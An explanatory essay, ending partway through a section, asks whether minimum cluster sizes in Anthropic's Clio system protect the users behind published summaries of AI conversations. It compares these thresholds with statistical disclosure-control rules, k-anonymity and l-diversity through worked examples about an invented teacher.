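# Do minimum cluster sizes guarantee privacy in published summaries of AI conversations?

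## How conversation clusters are made and where the size rule applies

Companies that run AI chatbots have records of what a very large number of people ask for, and few other sources show as well how people use AI. Publishing the conversations would expose the users, so some companies sort similar conversations into groups, or clusters, and have a language model write a short title and description for each. They publish only these descriptions, called cluster summaries, with the number or share of conversations in each cluster. Before publication, they drop any cluster with too few conversations or too few users. This cut-off, the minimum cluster size, follows a long-standing practice of statistical offices, which withhold table entries that describe only a handful of people.

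A published cluster titled "people asking how to tell an employer about an illness" might contain at least 50 users, including a teacher who does not want her school to know. The minimum size might guarantee that no reader of the summary can connect her with it, whatever else that reader knows, or it might only make the connection less likely than it would be in a group of two. A company can truthfully offer the weaker protection even if it cannot offer the guarantee.

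Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has documented its own system in unusual detail. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) even gives the wording of the prompts. The company has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026 it let three outside research groups (at Stanford, at Oxford and at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models) investigate their own questions in roughly 250,000 conversations each. It then released the aggregate data to the public, so cluster summaries now reach readers whom the company did not choose and whose background knowledge it cannot check.

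### One conversation through the pipeline

Dana, an invented primary-school teacher, writes to Claude that she works at Elmscote Primary and learned in March that she has multiple sclerosis. She says she wants to tell her head teacher, Mr Oakes, and ask him to take her off playground duty.

Clio starts from a random sample of conversations, so Dana's may never enter the analysis. If it does, Clio first extracts facets, which are answers to a fixed set of questions about each conversation. A simple program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For the rest, a Claude model reads the transcript and answers a question like "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The prompt allows two sentences at most and forbids names, locations, phone numbers and all proper nouns. It also asks the model to be specific about sensitive topics, since analysts who monitor for misuse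 need that detail. These instructions should remove Elmscote and Mr Oakes, but the illness can stay because it is not a proper noun. For Dana, the model might answer that the user wants advice on telling a school manager about a multiple sclerosis diagnosis and asking for lighter duties.

From here on, the grouping depends only on that sentence, not on the conversation. A second model turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that gives its position in a space where sentences with similar meanings are close together. An algorithm called k-means then groups the sentences around k centre points, with k chosen in advance by the analysts. It assigns each sentence to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its sentences, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. Tamkin and colleagues assume 1,000 base clusters in a cost estimate for a run of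 100,000 conversations, an average of 100 per cluster. But the algorithm does not make the clusters equal in size, so one could contain only three conversations.

If k is 1,000, Dana's sentence might be grouped with 139 others about illness at work. If k is 20,000, the average cluster shrinks to five conversations, and hers might be grouped with those of the few other teachers who have the same diagnosis. The paper says that k can run to many thousands but withholds the exact values, because someone running a network of abusive accounts could use them to work out how much traffic they could send without it showing up as a distinct cluster.

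Clio then applies the size rule, keeping a cluster only if it meets two minimums, one for conversations and one for distinct accounts. The second is needed because one person who returned to the same rare problem 200 times could meet a minimum on conversations alone. Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (2024), explains that the rule exists because low-frequency topics might be specific to individuals. The announcement describes the rule less precisely than the paper does, referring to "unique users or conversations", while the paper requires enough of both. Tamkin and colleagues give no figure for either minimum. If both were 50, Dana's cluster would be kept, since it holds 140 conversations from 118 accounts.

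According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company merges some clusters that are too small to meet the thresholds individually instead of dropping them, so some released clusters combine distinct activities. Had k been 20,000, Dana's handful of teachers might have been merged with other small groups until the total reached 50. If the description then mentions each activity in turn, the figure of 50 is correct for the whole cluster, but a reader can't tell how many people are behind any one activity, and there could be only four.

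Next, a Claude model names the cluster. It receives a random sample of 50 facet answers from the cluster and the 50 answers from other clusters that are closest to its centre, then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. Dana's answer has about a 36 per cent chance of being in the sample from her cluster. The model is instructed to write a title that fits most of the answers, not just one or two, which helps protect Dana's privacy. The title should also distinguish the cluster from its neighbours, which encourages detail. The model is again told to leave out private information. The title might be "Get advice on disclosing a health condition at work".

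Finally, another Claude model reads the title and description and scores them from 1 (identifies a person or a very small group) to 5 (no identifying detail), and the system removes clusters that contain private information. Information about a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15, also counts as private. Tamkin and colleagues explain that this auditor looks for text that is too specific "despite meeting our quantitative minimum aggregation thresholds", so the designers evidently expected such cases. The minimum applies to the number of accounts and not to the wording, so a cluster from 118 accounts can still have a description that names one school.

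The auditor's scale measures how identifiable a description is, not how sensitive it is. In the worked examples in the auditor's prompt, a request for help with the website of a named bubble-tea shop scores 2, while a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts scores 5, the safest mark. Dana's cluster passes easily. Clio then sorts the base clusters into broader categories for browsing, where her conversation remains only as one unit in a count of 140. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic staff also read every cluster before outside researchers received it.

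The description may not be true of everyone in the cluster. When Tamkin and colleagues checked assignments by hand, an average of 3 per cent of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Anthropic also estimates that about a tenth of conversations on its Claude.ai site span several topics, although the system files each under just one cluster. So even a reader who knew that Dana's conversation was in the cluster could not be quite certain what she had asked. This uncertainty gives her some protection, but it comes from error, so better models would reduce it, and nobody has set a minimum level for it.

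### What a reader could learn about one person

Statistical offices have standard terms for the privacy harm at issue. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide by authors from several European statistical offices, defines a disclosure as someone learning something new about another person or organisation from released data. The two types are identity disclosure, in which someone links a released record to a particular person, and attribute disclosure, in which someone connects a fact with a particular person, possibly without finding that person's record. The glossary calls the latter "attribution independent of identification".

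Anthropic applies both ideas to conversations in its list of harms that its releases should prevent. Showing that a named person used Claude to discuss their bankruptcy would be an identity disclosure. Inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition would be an attribute disclosure, even if no published text states it. The company also lists small-group disclosure, such as learning something sensitive about the members of a recognisable local congregation. It does not consider it a harm to learn that some Claude users are job hunting, because that is true of millions of people and identifies none of them.

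The best-known mathematical rule about group sizes is k-anonymity, which Sweeney (2002) proposed in *k-anonymity* for tables with one row per person. She started from the medical records of about 135,000 Massachusetts state employees and their families. The state agency that held the records believed they were anonymous and passed them on to researchers and industry, but they still contained postcode, birth date and sex. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars, and it had the same three details alongside names. Six people on the list had the birth date of William Weld, then the state's governor. Three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode, so Sweeney could identify his medical records.

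Postcode, birth date and sex form a quasi-identifier, a set of attributes that together can identify a person because outsiders can look them up elsewhere. The diagnosis is the sensitive attribute, what an attacker wants to learn. A table satisfies k-anonymity if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. The invented clinic table below satisfies it for k = 3, with age band and postcode area as the quasi-identifier.

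| Row | Age band | Postcode area | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–39 | N1 | Asthma |
| 2 | 30–39 | N1 | Diabetes |
| 3 | 30–39 | N1 | Migraine |
| 4 | 40–49 | E8 | Depression |
| 5 | 40–49 | E8 | Depression |
| 6 | 40–49 | E8 | Depression |

Suppose an attacker knows that a colleague who attended this clinic is 34 and lives in N1. Three rows fit, each with a different diagnosis, so the attacker cannot tell which diagnosis is the colleague's. If the colleague is instead 44 and lives in E8, three rows also fit, but all three list depression. The attacker still cannot tell which row is the colleague's, so there is no identity disclosure, but now knows that the colleague has depression. This is attribute disclosure, and it happens even though the table fully meets the rule.

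K-anonymity guarantees only that nobody can match fewer than k people by linking a table to outside sources through its quasi-identifier. This guarantee depends on Sweeney's assumption that the data holder has correctly listed every attribute outsiders could use for linking. She concedes that a data holder cannot always know what each recipient knows. She also writes that the property "does not guarantee individuals cannot be identified", because other kinds of inference remain possible.

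Like k-anonymity, a minimum cluster size requires each group to have enough members. But k-anonymity also requires the rows in a group to share their identifying attributes, such as age, postcode and occupation, while members of a cluster may have only a topic in common.

The letter k has unrelated meanings in k-means, where it is the number of clusters, and k-anonymity, where it is the smallest permitted group size. On the same data, raising k makes the typical cluster smaller in k-means but makes the smallest group larger in k-anonymity. Readers therefore can't judge how well Clio protects anyone's privacy from a statement that it uses k-means with a k of several thousand.

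### What Anthropic claims for the threshold

Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio's "rich textual descriptions" make formal guarantees such as k-anonymity and differential privacy difficult to apply, and they do not present Clio as k-anonymous. They do not explain the difficulty, but part of it follows from Sweeney's definition of k-anonymity, which requires someone to list the quasi-identifiers. These are columns in a table, but almost any phrase in a sentence could be one. The combination of a school job and a wish to give up playground duty might be enough for colleagues to identify Dana. Differential privacy raises a different problem. It requires a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a company publishes, and here a language model writes the published sentence after reading 50 others.

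Instead of a formal guarantee, the system relies on four layers: the instruction to omit private details from facet answers, the two minimums, the same kind of instruction at the naming step, and the audit. The paper states that "no single layer can perfectly guarantee user privacy" and bases its case on tests of the layers together, in which private information in the final summaries fell to undetectable levels. These tests cover only the conversations and kinds of leak that the testers tried. They do not establish what a determined reader with unusual background knowledge could work out.

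The paper names two ways the layers could fall short. Aggregate data that exposes no individual could still reveal sensitive facts about a whole community, and no minimum number of users rules that out. Failures could also be correlated across stages. This is plausible because three of the four layers consist of Claude models following instructions, and a detail that one model does not recognise as identifying may get past the next for the same reason. The fourth layer, the size rule, only counts conversations and accounts, so a program can apply it without judgement and anyone who knows the minimums can say exactly what it requires. That makes it the natural place to look for a guarantee, though its designers do not offer it as one.

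Anthropic's language for the general public is firmer. Its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, says that the thresholds make each insight represent a "meaningful diversity of users and inputs", and that this guards against identification of an individual's usage patterns. The page's strongest claim, that testing has validated that the outputs contain no identifiable private information, is based on tests of the whole system and not on the threshold. The 2024 announcement was more cautious. In it, Anthropic said that its systems might not catch certain kinds of private information.

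When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, Tamkin and colleagues report, it switches off both the minimums and the audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. This is because a minimum on accounts would hide the small groups that such an investigation is trying to find. In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were acting together, and removed them. The size rule therefore applies to what analysts see in research runs and what outside researchers and the public receive. In Dana's case, it affects what Mr Oakes could learn from a published dataset, but not what Anthropic's safety staff can trace to her account.

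## What official statistics establishes about minimum group sizes

Clio borrows what statisticians call the minimum-frequency rule. A statistical office picks a number and withholds any table cell with fewer people or firms behind it. The common choice is three, according to sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, the chapter on tables of sums in the online edition of the handbook by Hundepool and colleagues. Other offices use five, ten or eleven, some with much better reasons than others.

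### Where the numbers come from

The argument for a minimum of three is that either person in a cell of two can use subtraction to find the other's value. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), guidance for statisticians in the UK civil service, gives an example where two people earn £400 a week on average. If one of them earns £300, she can work out that the other earns £500. With a third person in the cell, she could work out only what the other two earn together. This is why Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there’s ever been*, treats three as the only threshold with an objective basis, provided the members of a cell do not pool what they know.

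If m members of a cell pool their figures, they can subtract them from the published total. This reveals another person's figure if only one other person is in the cell, so the cell needs at least m + 2 people. A minimum of 10 therefore withstands a coalition of up to eight, but a statistical office rarely knows how large a coalition to expect. sdcTools gives the example of a cell of 100 companies, 99 of which are on the stock market and must publish their figures. Anyone can subtract those 99 figures from the total, so only a minimum of 101 would protect the last company. The chapter concludes that a minimum above three "normally does not make much sense".

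One source of the number five is the UK's Statistics of Trade Act 1947, which forbids official reports from disclosing the number of returns received about the production of an article if there were fewer than five. The Government Analysis Function also cites the Act for the minimum number of contributors to a cell in business tables.

Ten has become the most popular minimum cell size for research outputs worldwide, although secure facilities in the UK public sector alone use values from three to thirty. Ritchie knows of no justification for ten beyond its popularity. Until 2003 the UK's Office for National Statistics required at least three people per cell in research outputs. The team running its secure laboratory for outside researchers felt that three was too low and did not show that they took the checks seriously. In some simulations they had, since lost, the risk of someone working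 out small counts by comparing tables became negligible above a threshold of about five. Ritchie reports that the team settled on ten because one researcher already used it as his personal threshold and a straw poll of other users found it acceptable.

The best-known example of a minimum of eleven comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. CMS bars researchers from reporting any count from 1 to 10. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024), written by the centre that helps researchers use CMS data, states that the rule is meant to avoid releasing information that could identify individual patients, but gives no calculation that leads to eleven. CMS also applies the policy to its own public data, and others have copied it. Duke University's *Cell Size Suppression Requirements*, which lists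 the rules for health datasets, includes several other datasets with the same 1–10 rule, one of which expressly follows CMS.

US cancer statisticians leave out rates based on fewer than about 16 cases, a threshold calculated for statistical reliability. *Suppression of Incidence (and Death) Rates (and Trends) and Case Counts* gives the derivation. If cases occur at random and independently, the standard error of a count is its square root. For 16 cases that is 4, or 25 per cent of the count, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is about as wide as the rate itself. Below 16 cases, a rate is too noisy to be useful. The same page mentions confidentiality as a further reason for having some threshold, but the calculation does not take it into account.

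### When one contributor dominates

The Government Analysis Function calls a minimum number of contributors "a necessary condition, but not a sufficient one". In business statistics, a total can meet the minimum and still reveal roughly how much one large firm contributed. Suppose ten bakeries in a district have a combined turnover of £1,000,000. The largest accounts for £900,000, the second largest for £40,000, and the other eight share £60,000. The cell meets a minimum of ten, but anyone who knows that the district has one big bakery can use the published total as an estimate of its turnover and be only 11 per cent too high. The owner of the second-largest bakery can subtract her own £40,000 and get £960,000, which is less than 7 per cent too high.

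Statisticians have two rules for such cells. Under the first, the dominance rule, they withhold a cell if its largest contributor, or its largest few combined, supply more than a set share of the total. The UK guidance gives example limits of 75 per cent for the largest contributor and 90 per cent for the largest two. The big bakery supplies 90 per cent and the top two supply 94 per cent, so the cell exceeds both limits.

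The p% rule starts from what the second-largest contributor can work out. With T for the total and x₁ and x₂ for the two largest contributions, a cell is unsafe if

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the total from the smaller contributors, which is the error in the runner-up's estimate because she can't subtract it. Here it is £60,000. With p at 10, the right side is £90,000, so the office withholds the cell. If the ten bakeries had each turned over £100,000, the left side would be £800,000 and the right side £10,000, and the office could safely publish the cell.

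sdcTools prefers the p% rule to a dominance rule that looks only at the largest contributor. In a cell worth 100,000 where the top two supply 50,000 and 49,000, the largest has only half the total and passes easily. Yet the runner-up can estimate the largest contribution to within 2 per cent.

These rules are better founded than a minimum group size of ten alone, because each is based on explicit assumptions about what an attacker knows and how close an estimate the office will tolerate. But the office still has to choose the tolerance, p, which is typically between 5 and 25. At 5, the bakery cell would pass, because £60,000 is more than £45,000. The UK guidance also advises offices to keep p and the minimum group size confidential, because knowing them weakens the protection.

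### When everyone in the cell shares the fact

A table can also reveal personal information when everyone in a group shares the same attribute. The Government Analysis Function's companion guidance on administrative data includes a table of women in a small area who claim one of three benefits. Twelve of them are aged 25 to 49, and all twelve claim housing benefit. The count of 12 and the zeros for the other two benefits would satisfy the Medicare rule. But anyone who knows that a neighbour of that age is in the table can tell which benefit she claims. This is called group disclosure. The clinic table's three depression cases have the same weakness, and the homogeneity attack exploits it in k-anonymous tables. A larger group would not prevent the disclosure if everyone in it still claimed the same benefit.

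*Frequency tables*, the chapter on counts in the sdcTools handbook, calls group disclosure "a much neglected threat". It also describes a variant in which the attacker belongs to the group. If five of the six divorced people in an area work full time and one works part time, the part-timer can tell that the other five work full time.

Some health departments have rules aimed at this problem. The Ohio Department of Health permits a table if at least ten people in the population do not have the condition. The benefits table would fail such a test, because everyone aged 25 to 49 in it receives housing benefit. But passing the test does not guarantee that a table is safe to publish either. The Utah Department of Health and Human Services' *Data suppression/data aggregation guidelines* (2024) warn that publishing 85 cases of a condition in a town of 100 people may be problematic, although 15 residents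 do not have it. The same guidelines say that five cases in the whole state may be fine to report.

Clusters group similar conversations, so apart from a few misfiled ones, everyone in Dana's cluster asked about disclosing a health condition at work. If Mr Oakes found out that her conversation was in the cluster, he would learn that she had asked about this, whether the cluster held 50 users or 5,000. She is protected because he doesn't know she is in it. Statisticians call knowing that someone is in the data "response knowledge", and the UK guidance treats sampling as a partial defence against it, because someone who fits the description may not be in the sample. Clio also works from a random sample, so even a head teacher who knows that Dana uses Claude can't assume that the published figures include her, whatever the minimum cluster size.

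### Working out a hidden count

Withholding a cell does little good if readers can work out its value. Suppose Dana's education authority publishes the number of staff who asked for lighter duties on health grounds and withholds any count below five. The table below shows invented counts before any are withheld.

| | North | South | East | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary schools | 20 | 3 | 17 | 40 |
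| Secondary schools | 15 | 12 | 23 | 50 |
| Colleges | 25 | 15 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 60 | 150 |

The authority has to withhold the 3, but a reader can recover it by subtracting the other primary-school figures from their total, 40 − 20 − 17. Withholding the 17 as well blocks that calculation but not the one for the South column, where 30 − 12 − 15 also gives 3. The authority must therefore withhold a rectangle of four cells: the 3, the 17, the 12 and the 23. A reader then knows that the first two add up to 20, the last two to 35, the two in the South to 15 and the two in the East to 40. Every value from 0 to 15 for the first cell fits these sums. Statisticians call this range the feasibility interval, and they call withholding the three other figures, which are harmless in themselves, secondary suppression.

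Even this protection can fail against an insider. If the only two withheld cells in a row each have a single contributor, either contributor can subtract the published cells and their own figure from the row total to get the other's figure. sdcTools therefore rejects this pattern.

Secondary suppression works within one table, or across a set of tables that the office protects together, but a further table can undo it. The first table showed that 20 staff in northern primary schools had asked for lighter duties. Suppose the authority later answers an information request by giving the same count without Elmscote, which is 19. Subtracting one count from the other, which is called differencing, shows that exactly one person at Elmscote asked. Both counts are well above the minimum, and the result would be the same with 200 and 199.

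No minimum group size can rule out disclosure by subtracting one table from another. Ritchie points out that for any table there is another that would leave a count of one when subtracted from it. To prove a table safe, an office would have to know every other table that anyone had made or would ever make from the same data. Offices can plan their regular publications together and check the likely overlaps, but they can't check every possible pair of tables.

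A higher minimum might still make such accidents rarer. Ritchie tested thresholds from 3 to 30 on simulated datasets and found that the result depended on what counted as a failure. In one set-up, he compared the row totals of two tables whose small cells had been removed. With 500 people in the data, the share of simulations in which no count of 1 or 2 could be recovered rose from 22 per cent at a threshold of 3 to 57 per cent at 10 and 93 per cent at 30. He then counted it as a failure if any figure below the threshold could be recovered. With 5,000 people, a threshold of 3 never failed and a threshold of 10 almost never did, but a threshold of 30 failed in half of the simulations.

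Part of that reversal follows from the definition, since more figures count as secret when the threshold is 30. But a higher threshold also removes more cells, and a cell removed from one table may be recoverable from another. Ritchie found no threshold at which the risk dropped consistently, and no evidence that ten was better or worse than any other number. In a real survey dataset of about 19,000 people, however, he could not recover any count of 1 or 2 in any of his set-ups.

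Anthropic says that subtracting one study's figures from another's (differencing) does not isolate anyone, because each study draws its own random sample from its own time window. It would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time. Within a single study, however, several facets describe the same conversations, and their figures must add up to the same totals.

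### The one remaining "high"

Anthropic's 2026 threat model, which lists the attacks its releases should withstand, includes a case of this kind. Some studies sort every conversation into fixed categories, and Anthropic withholds any category with too few users. A cluster of 100 conversations might then show 70 per cent with "low" user frustration and 29 per cent with "medium". The shares must add up to 100 per cent, so the withheld category, "high", contains exactly one conversation. Anthropic would count this as a privacy harm only if the recovered figure led to an identity disclosure or another harm on its list.

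Medicare researchers could not publish a table like this. In a similar example from ResDAC, one table shows 200 white patients with diabetes and another shows that 4 per cent of them have stage III cancer. Four per cent of 200 is eight, so the tables break the policy, whether or not anyone shows that a reader could identify any of the eight. UK survey guidance likewise permits percentages only if readers cannot deduce that a figure is based on one or two people.

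Still, Anthropic has a fair point that the number reveals little on its own, since a reader learns only that someone was highly frustrated with a chatbot. Ritchie accepts that even a published count of one seldom exposes anybody, because the reader must also know that a particular person is in the data and is the only one who fits. Statistical offices avoid such counts partly out of caution and partly to be seen to take confidentiality seriously.

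The argument weakens when the category helps to identify someone. Suppose a facet for Dana's cluster recorded the user's workplace, with 90 conversations from offices, 49 from hospitals and a withheld figure for schools. The cluster has 140 conversations, so one came from a school. Mr Oakes may suspect Dana, but many teachers use Claude, and he can't yet tell that it was her. Now suppose the study also breaks the workplaces down by type of illness. Anthropic would withhold the figures for schools, but if it published the totals for each illness and the figures for offices and hospitals, subtraction would show which illness the school employee had. sdcTools describes the same process with a census-style table in which a single woman is the only person in her category in an area, and a second table adds her working hours. Each further table adds a fact about the same person, and whether Mr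 Oakes can eventually identify Dana from those facts depends on what he already knows.

So Anthropic is right that the recovered "high" need not harm anyone. But if readers can work out a count of one, the minimum no longer ensures even that every figure they can obtain covers a minimum number of users. The company has to judge case by case whether a small figure is dangerous, so privacy depends on that judgement and isn't guaranteed by the minimum. Many statisticians would find this approach reasonable. The Government Analysis Function describes disclosure control as "a risk management not a risk elimination exercise", and the UK's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health has dropped its blanket ban on results linked to fewer than five people. Its *Managing data disclosure risks in public reports and dashboards* replaces the ban with an assessment of each dataset.

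Raising the minimum would do little to prevent this leak. Ritchie simulated tables that give a group's size and the percentage with a common trait, from which readers can work out how many people lack it. With 5,000 people in the data, 28 per cent of the simulations had no implied count of 1 or 2, whether the threshold was 3, 10 or 15. At a threshold of 30, the figure was 36 per cent. He suggests that clearer guidance for the people who check the tables, or software that requires complete categories, might help more.

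A publisher can fix this in two simple ways. The first is to combine categories, so that the cluster shows 70 per cent "low" and 30 per cent "medium or high". ResDAC recommends the same for its cancer table. The second is to round the shares, which works only if the cluster is large enough. In a cluster of 1,000, shares rounded to 70 and 29 per cent leave anywhere from about 0 to 20 conversations in the remaining category, but in a cluster of 100, whole percentages give the exact counts.

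Anthropic already uses a form of the first repair when it merges open-ended clusters that are too small. Unlike dropping them, merging leaves no gap in the totals for a reader to fill. But statistical offices also give the merged group a broader label. When ResDAC combines 94 patients aged 80 to 84 with six aged 85 or over, the new row is labeled "80+ years", so a reader cannot tell the two groups apart. Merged clusters may have no such natural label, and a description that lists each activity separately partly undoes the merging.

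### People, accounts and conversations

All these rules count contributors, so an office must first decide what counts as one. A company with branches in several towns may send in three returns, but a cell containing only those three returns has one contributor. sdcTools therefore tells offices to add up everything from one company before they apply any rule. In the UK, statisticians usually apply the minimum to enterprise groups, meaning all firms under common ownership. One argument for a minimum of ten in 2003 was that it allowed for several returns from the same business, so part of the margin was meant to cover miscounting.

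The Medicare rule applies to whatever a cell counts, whether patients, admissions or services. Read literally, it would allow a count of eleven admissions even if they all belonged to one patient. Anthropic's rule is stricter here because it sets separate minimums for conversations and accounts.

Minimums for both conversations and accounts still do not limit any one account's share of a cluster. Suppose both minimums are 50, and a cluster has 500 conversations from 50 accounts. One user wrote 451 of the conversations and the other 49 users wrote one each. The cluster passes, although one person supplied 90 per cent of it. On average, about 45 of the 50 answers that the naming model reads would describe that person's conversations. The instruction to write a title that fits most of the answers normally protects individual users, but here it would lead the model to describe this one. A dominance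 rule for accounts would catch this cluster, and so would a limit of one conversation per account before the naming step.

Accounts also don't correspond exactly to people, since one person can open several and a family can share one. Even when the contributors are separate people, they may all belong to the same small organisation. The UK guidance warns that a cell may consist entirely of people from one school or prison, and advises offices to protect the institution as well as the individuals. If 60 teachers at Elmscote asked Claude about the same staffing dispute, the cluster would contain 60 accounts from one school. Anthropic left business customers out of its 2026 pilot, which makes such clusters less likely, and its list of harms also covers disclosures about organisations. But this cluster would still count as 60 users towards Anthropic's minimums, so the auditing model or a human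 reviewer would have to notice that they all work in the same place.

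## Proofs and counterexamples: where k-anonymity fails

Statistical offices mostly chose their minimum group sizes by custom or judgement. In the late 1990s, computer scientists began to look for conditions that a publisher could impose on data in advance to provably limit what anyone could learn from it. The first was k-anonymity, which Sweeney developed with Pierangela Samarati. Its proof covers less than the name suggests.

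### What the proof covers

A publisher usually makes a table k-anonymous by generalising the quasi-identifier, such as replacing the age 31 with "30–39" and the postcode 13053 with "130**", and by deleting rows that still stand out. An attacker who knows someone's age and postcode can then find that person's group, but the group has at least k rows, so his chance of picking the right one is at most 1/k. In *t-Closeness*, Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) limit this guarantee to attackers who know only the person's quasi-identifier values.

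At k = 50, such an attacker has at most a 2 per cent chance of finding the right row, and any k above 1 gives a meaningful bound. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) argue in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* that a publisher who relies on this bound should not need to test the finished table for re-identification. But an attacker can learn a diagnosis without finding the row, as with the three depression cases in the clinic table.

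### The neighbour and the pen-friend

In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues demonstrated this with an invented hospital table of twelve patients. The publisher has removed nationality and generalised age and postcode until the patients fall into three groups of four, which makes the table 4-anonymous.

| Rows | Postcode | Age | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 130** | Under 30 | Heart disease (2), viral infection (2) |
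| 5–8 | 1485* | 40 or over | Cancer (1), heart disease (1), viral infection (2) |
| 9–12 | 130** | 30–39 | Cancer (4) |

Alice sees an ambulance take her neighbour Bob to this hospital. She knows that he is 31 and lives in postcode 13053, so his row must be 9, 10, 11 or 12. All four patients have cancer, so she learns that Bob has cancer. This is called the homogeneity attack. Sweeney's own example of a 2-anonymous table has the same weakness in two places: both black women born in 1965 have hypertension, and both white men born in 1967 have chest pain.

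Alice also has a pen-friend in the hospital, a 21-year-old Japanese woman called Umeko who lives in postcode 13068. Umeko's row is one of the first four, so she has either heart disease or a viral infection. Alice knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people, so she concludes that Umeko almost certainly has a viral infection. The publisher removed nationality from the table, but this background-knowledge attack still works because Alice already knew Umeko's nationality.

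Machanavajjhala and colleagues derive a formula that covers both cases. It assumes an attacker who knows how common each condition is in every part of the population. Let n be the number of rows in the person's group with a given condition, and let r be how likely that condition is for someone like this person, relative to the group as a whole. The attacker's belief that the person has condition c is then

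P(c) = (n_c × r_c) / (sum of n_s × r_s over all conditions s)

In Bob's group, n is zero for every condition except cancer, so the answer is 1 whatever else Alice knows. For Umeko, suppose r is 1 for a viral infection and 1/50 for heart disease. The formula gives 2 / (2 + 2/50), or 98 per cent.

### Why a larger k is not enough

If Umeko's group had 100 patients with heart disease and 100 with a viral infection, the formula would give 100 / (100 + 2), which is again 98 per cent, because the size of the group cancels out. A larger group does help against an attacker who knows some of the other patients' diagnoses, since each diagnosis eliminates only one row. But knowing that Umeko is very unlikely to have heart disease makes every heart-disease row less likely to be hers, however many there are.

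Whether a larger k prevents the homogeneity attack depends on the data. Machanavajjhala and colleagues imagine a table of 60,000 people with three equally common conditions unrelated to age or postcode. The chance that all five people in a group share a condition is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. A 5-anonymous table with 12,000 groups would have about 148 such groups, exposing about 740 people. With groups of ten, the same calculation gives less than one such group in the whole table, so a larger k would almost eliminate the problem for this data.

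But real attributes are related. People of the same age, sex and education tend to have similar incomes, so grouping them by those attributes also tends to group them by income. Machanavajjhala and colleagues tested this on census records of 45,222 Americans, with income class as the sensitive attribute. They generated every k-anonymous table that was no more generalised than necessary. At k = 2, an average of 558 people per table were in groups where everyone had the same income class. At k = 50, the average was still 203, and all five tables had at least one such group.

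The results are worse if near-certainty is enough for the attacker. At k = 2, an average of 13,575 people were in groups where at least 95 per cent shared an income class. At k = 50, the average was still 8,002, so raising the minimum group size 25-fold reduced the number exposed by only about 40 per cent. Income had just two classes here, which makes uniform groups more likely. But the same problem occurred in 4.6 million sales records, where the sensitive attribute, cost, had 147 possible values. At k = 50, one of the three tables still had completely uniform groups.

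### Requiring variety within the group

The remedy that Machanavajjhala and colleagues propose, ℓ-diversity, adds a condition on the sensitive attribute. Each group must contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values. It would not be enough to count different values, because a group with 99 cancer patients and one flu patient has two. One of their precise versions therefore uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a group is spread over its values. If p_s is the share of the group with condition s, every group must satisfy

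−Σ p_s log p_s ≥ log ℓ

The two sides are equal when a group is split equally among ℓ conditions, and the left side is zero when everyone has the same condition. We can therefore read the measure as the number of equally common conditions that would leave a reader just as uncertain.

The hospital can meet a stricter standard by grouping its patients differently. In the new table, Bob is in a group of four people aged 40 or under in postcode 1305*. One has heart disease, one has a viral infection and two have cancer. The entropy is 1.04 with natural logarithms, which corresponds to 2.8 equally common conditions. Alice can now be only 50 per cent confident that Bob has cancer. Umeko's new group has the same mix of conditions. If Alice rules out heart disease, she will think Umeko probably has cancer, because two cancers and one viral infection remain. Umeko has a viral infection, so Alice does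 not learn the real diagnosis, but Li and colleagues note that a false belief about someone's health can also harm them.

An attacker has to rule out at least ℓ − 1 other diagnoses to be sure of a person's diagnosis in an ℓ-diverse group. The publisher does not need to know which facts the attacker has, but still has to guess how many the table should withstand. Machanavajjhala and colleagues concede that no informative release can guard against unlimited background knowledge, because the release may contain the one piece of information the attacker still lacked.

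A single fact can also be enough if the table has two sensitive attributes. Adapting an example from the same paper, suppose four patients in one group have these conditions and benefits:

| Patient | Condition | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer | Sick pay |
| 2 | Cancer | Housing benefit |
| 3 | Asthma | Disability benefit |
| 4 | Diabetes | Disability benefit |

Each column has three different values. But an attacker who learns that a neighbour in this group does not have cancer also learns that he claims disability benefit. To prevent this, a publisher has to check how much each sensitive attribute varies among people in a group who also share the other sensitive attributes, and every further attribute requires larger groups.

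The entropy rule also does not depend on what the values mean. Li and colleagues give the example of 10,000 people tested for a virus, 1 per cent of whom are positive. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results has the highest possible entropy, but a reader who knows that someone is in this group will put that person's risk of infection at 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Li and colleagues call this a skewness attack. A group with 49 positives and one negative has the same entropy as a group with one positive and 49 negatives, although the risk is 98 per cent in the first and 2 per cent in the second.

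The rule can also forbid harmless groups. If everyone in a group tested negative, the group has no diversity, but few people would mind a reader knowing that they are uninfected. If every group has to contain both results, the table can have at most 100 groups, because only 100 people are positive. The publisher would then have to blur ages and postcodes severely.

Values can also differ in name and still reveal much the same thing. Suppose the three people in a group have a gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer. The group is 3-diverse, but a reader learns that each of them has a stomach disease. To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues sorted the 14 occupations in census records of 30,162 people into three families of similar jobs. In 13 of the 21 least generalised tables that met the entropy rule for ℓ = 2, at least one group's members all belonged to the same family. One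 of those tables revealed the job family of 916 people.

### Keeping every group close to the average

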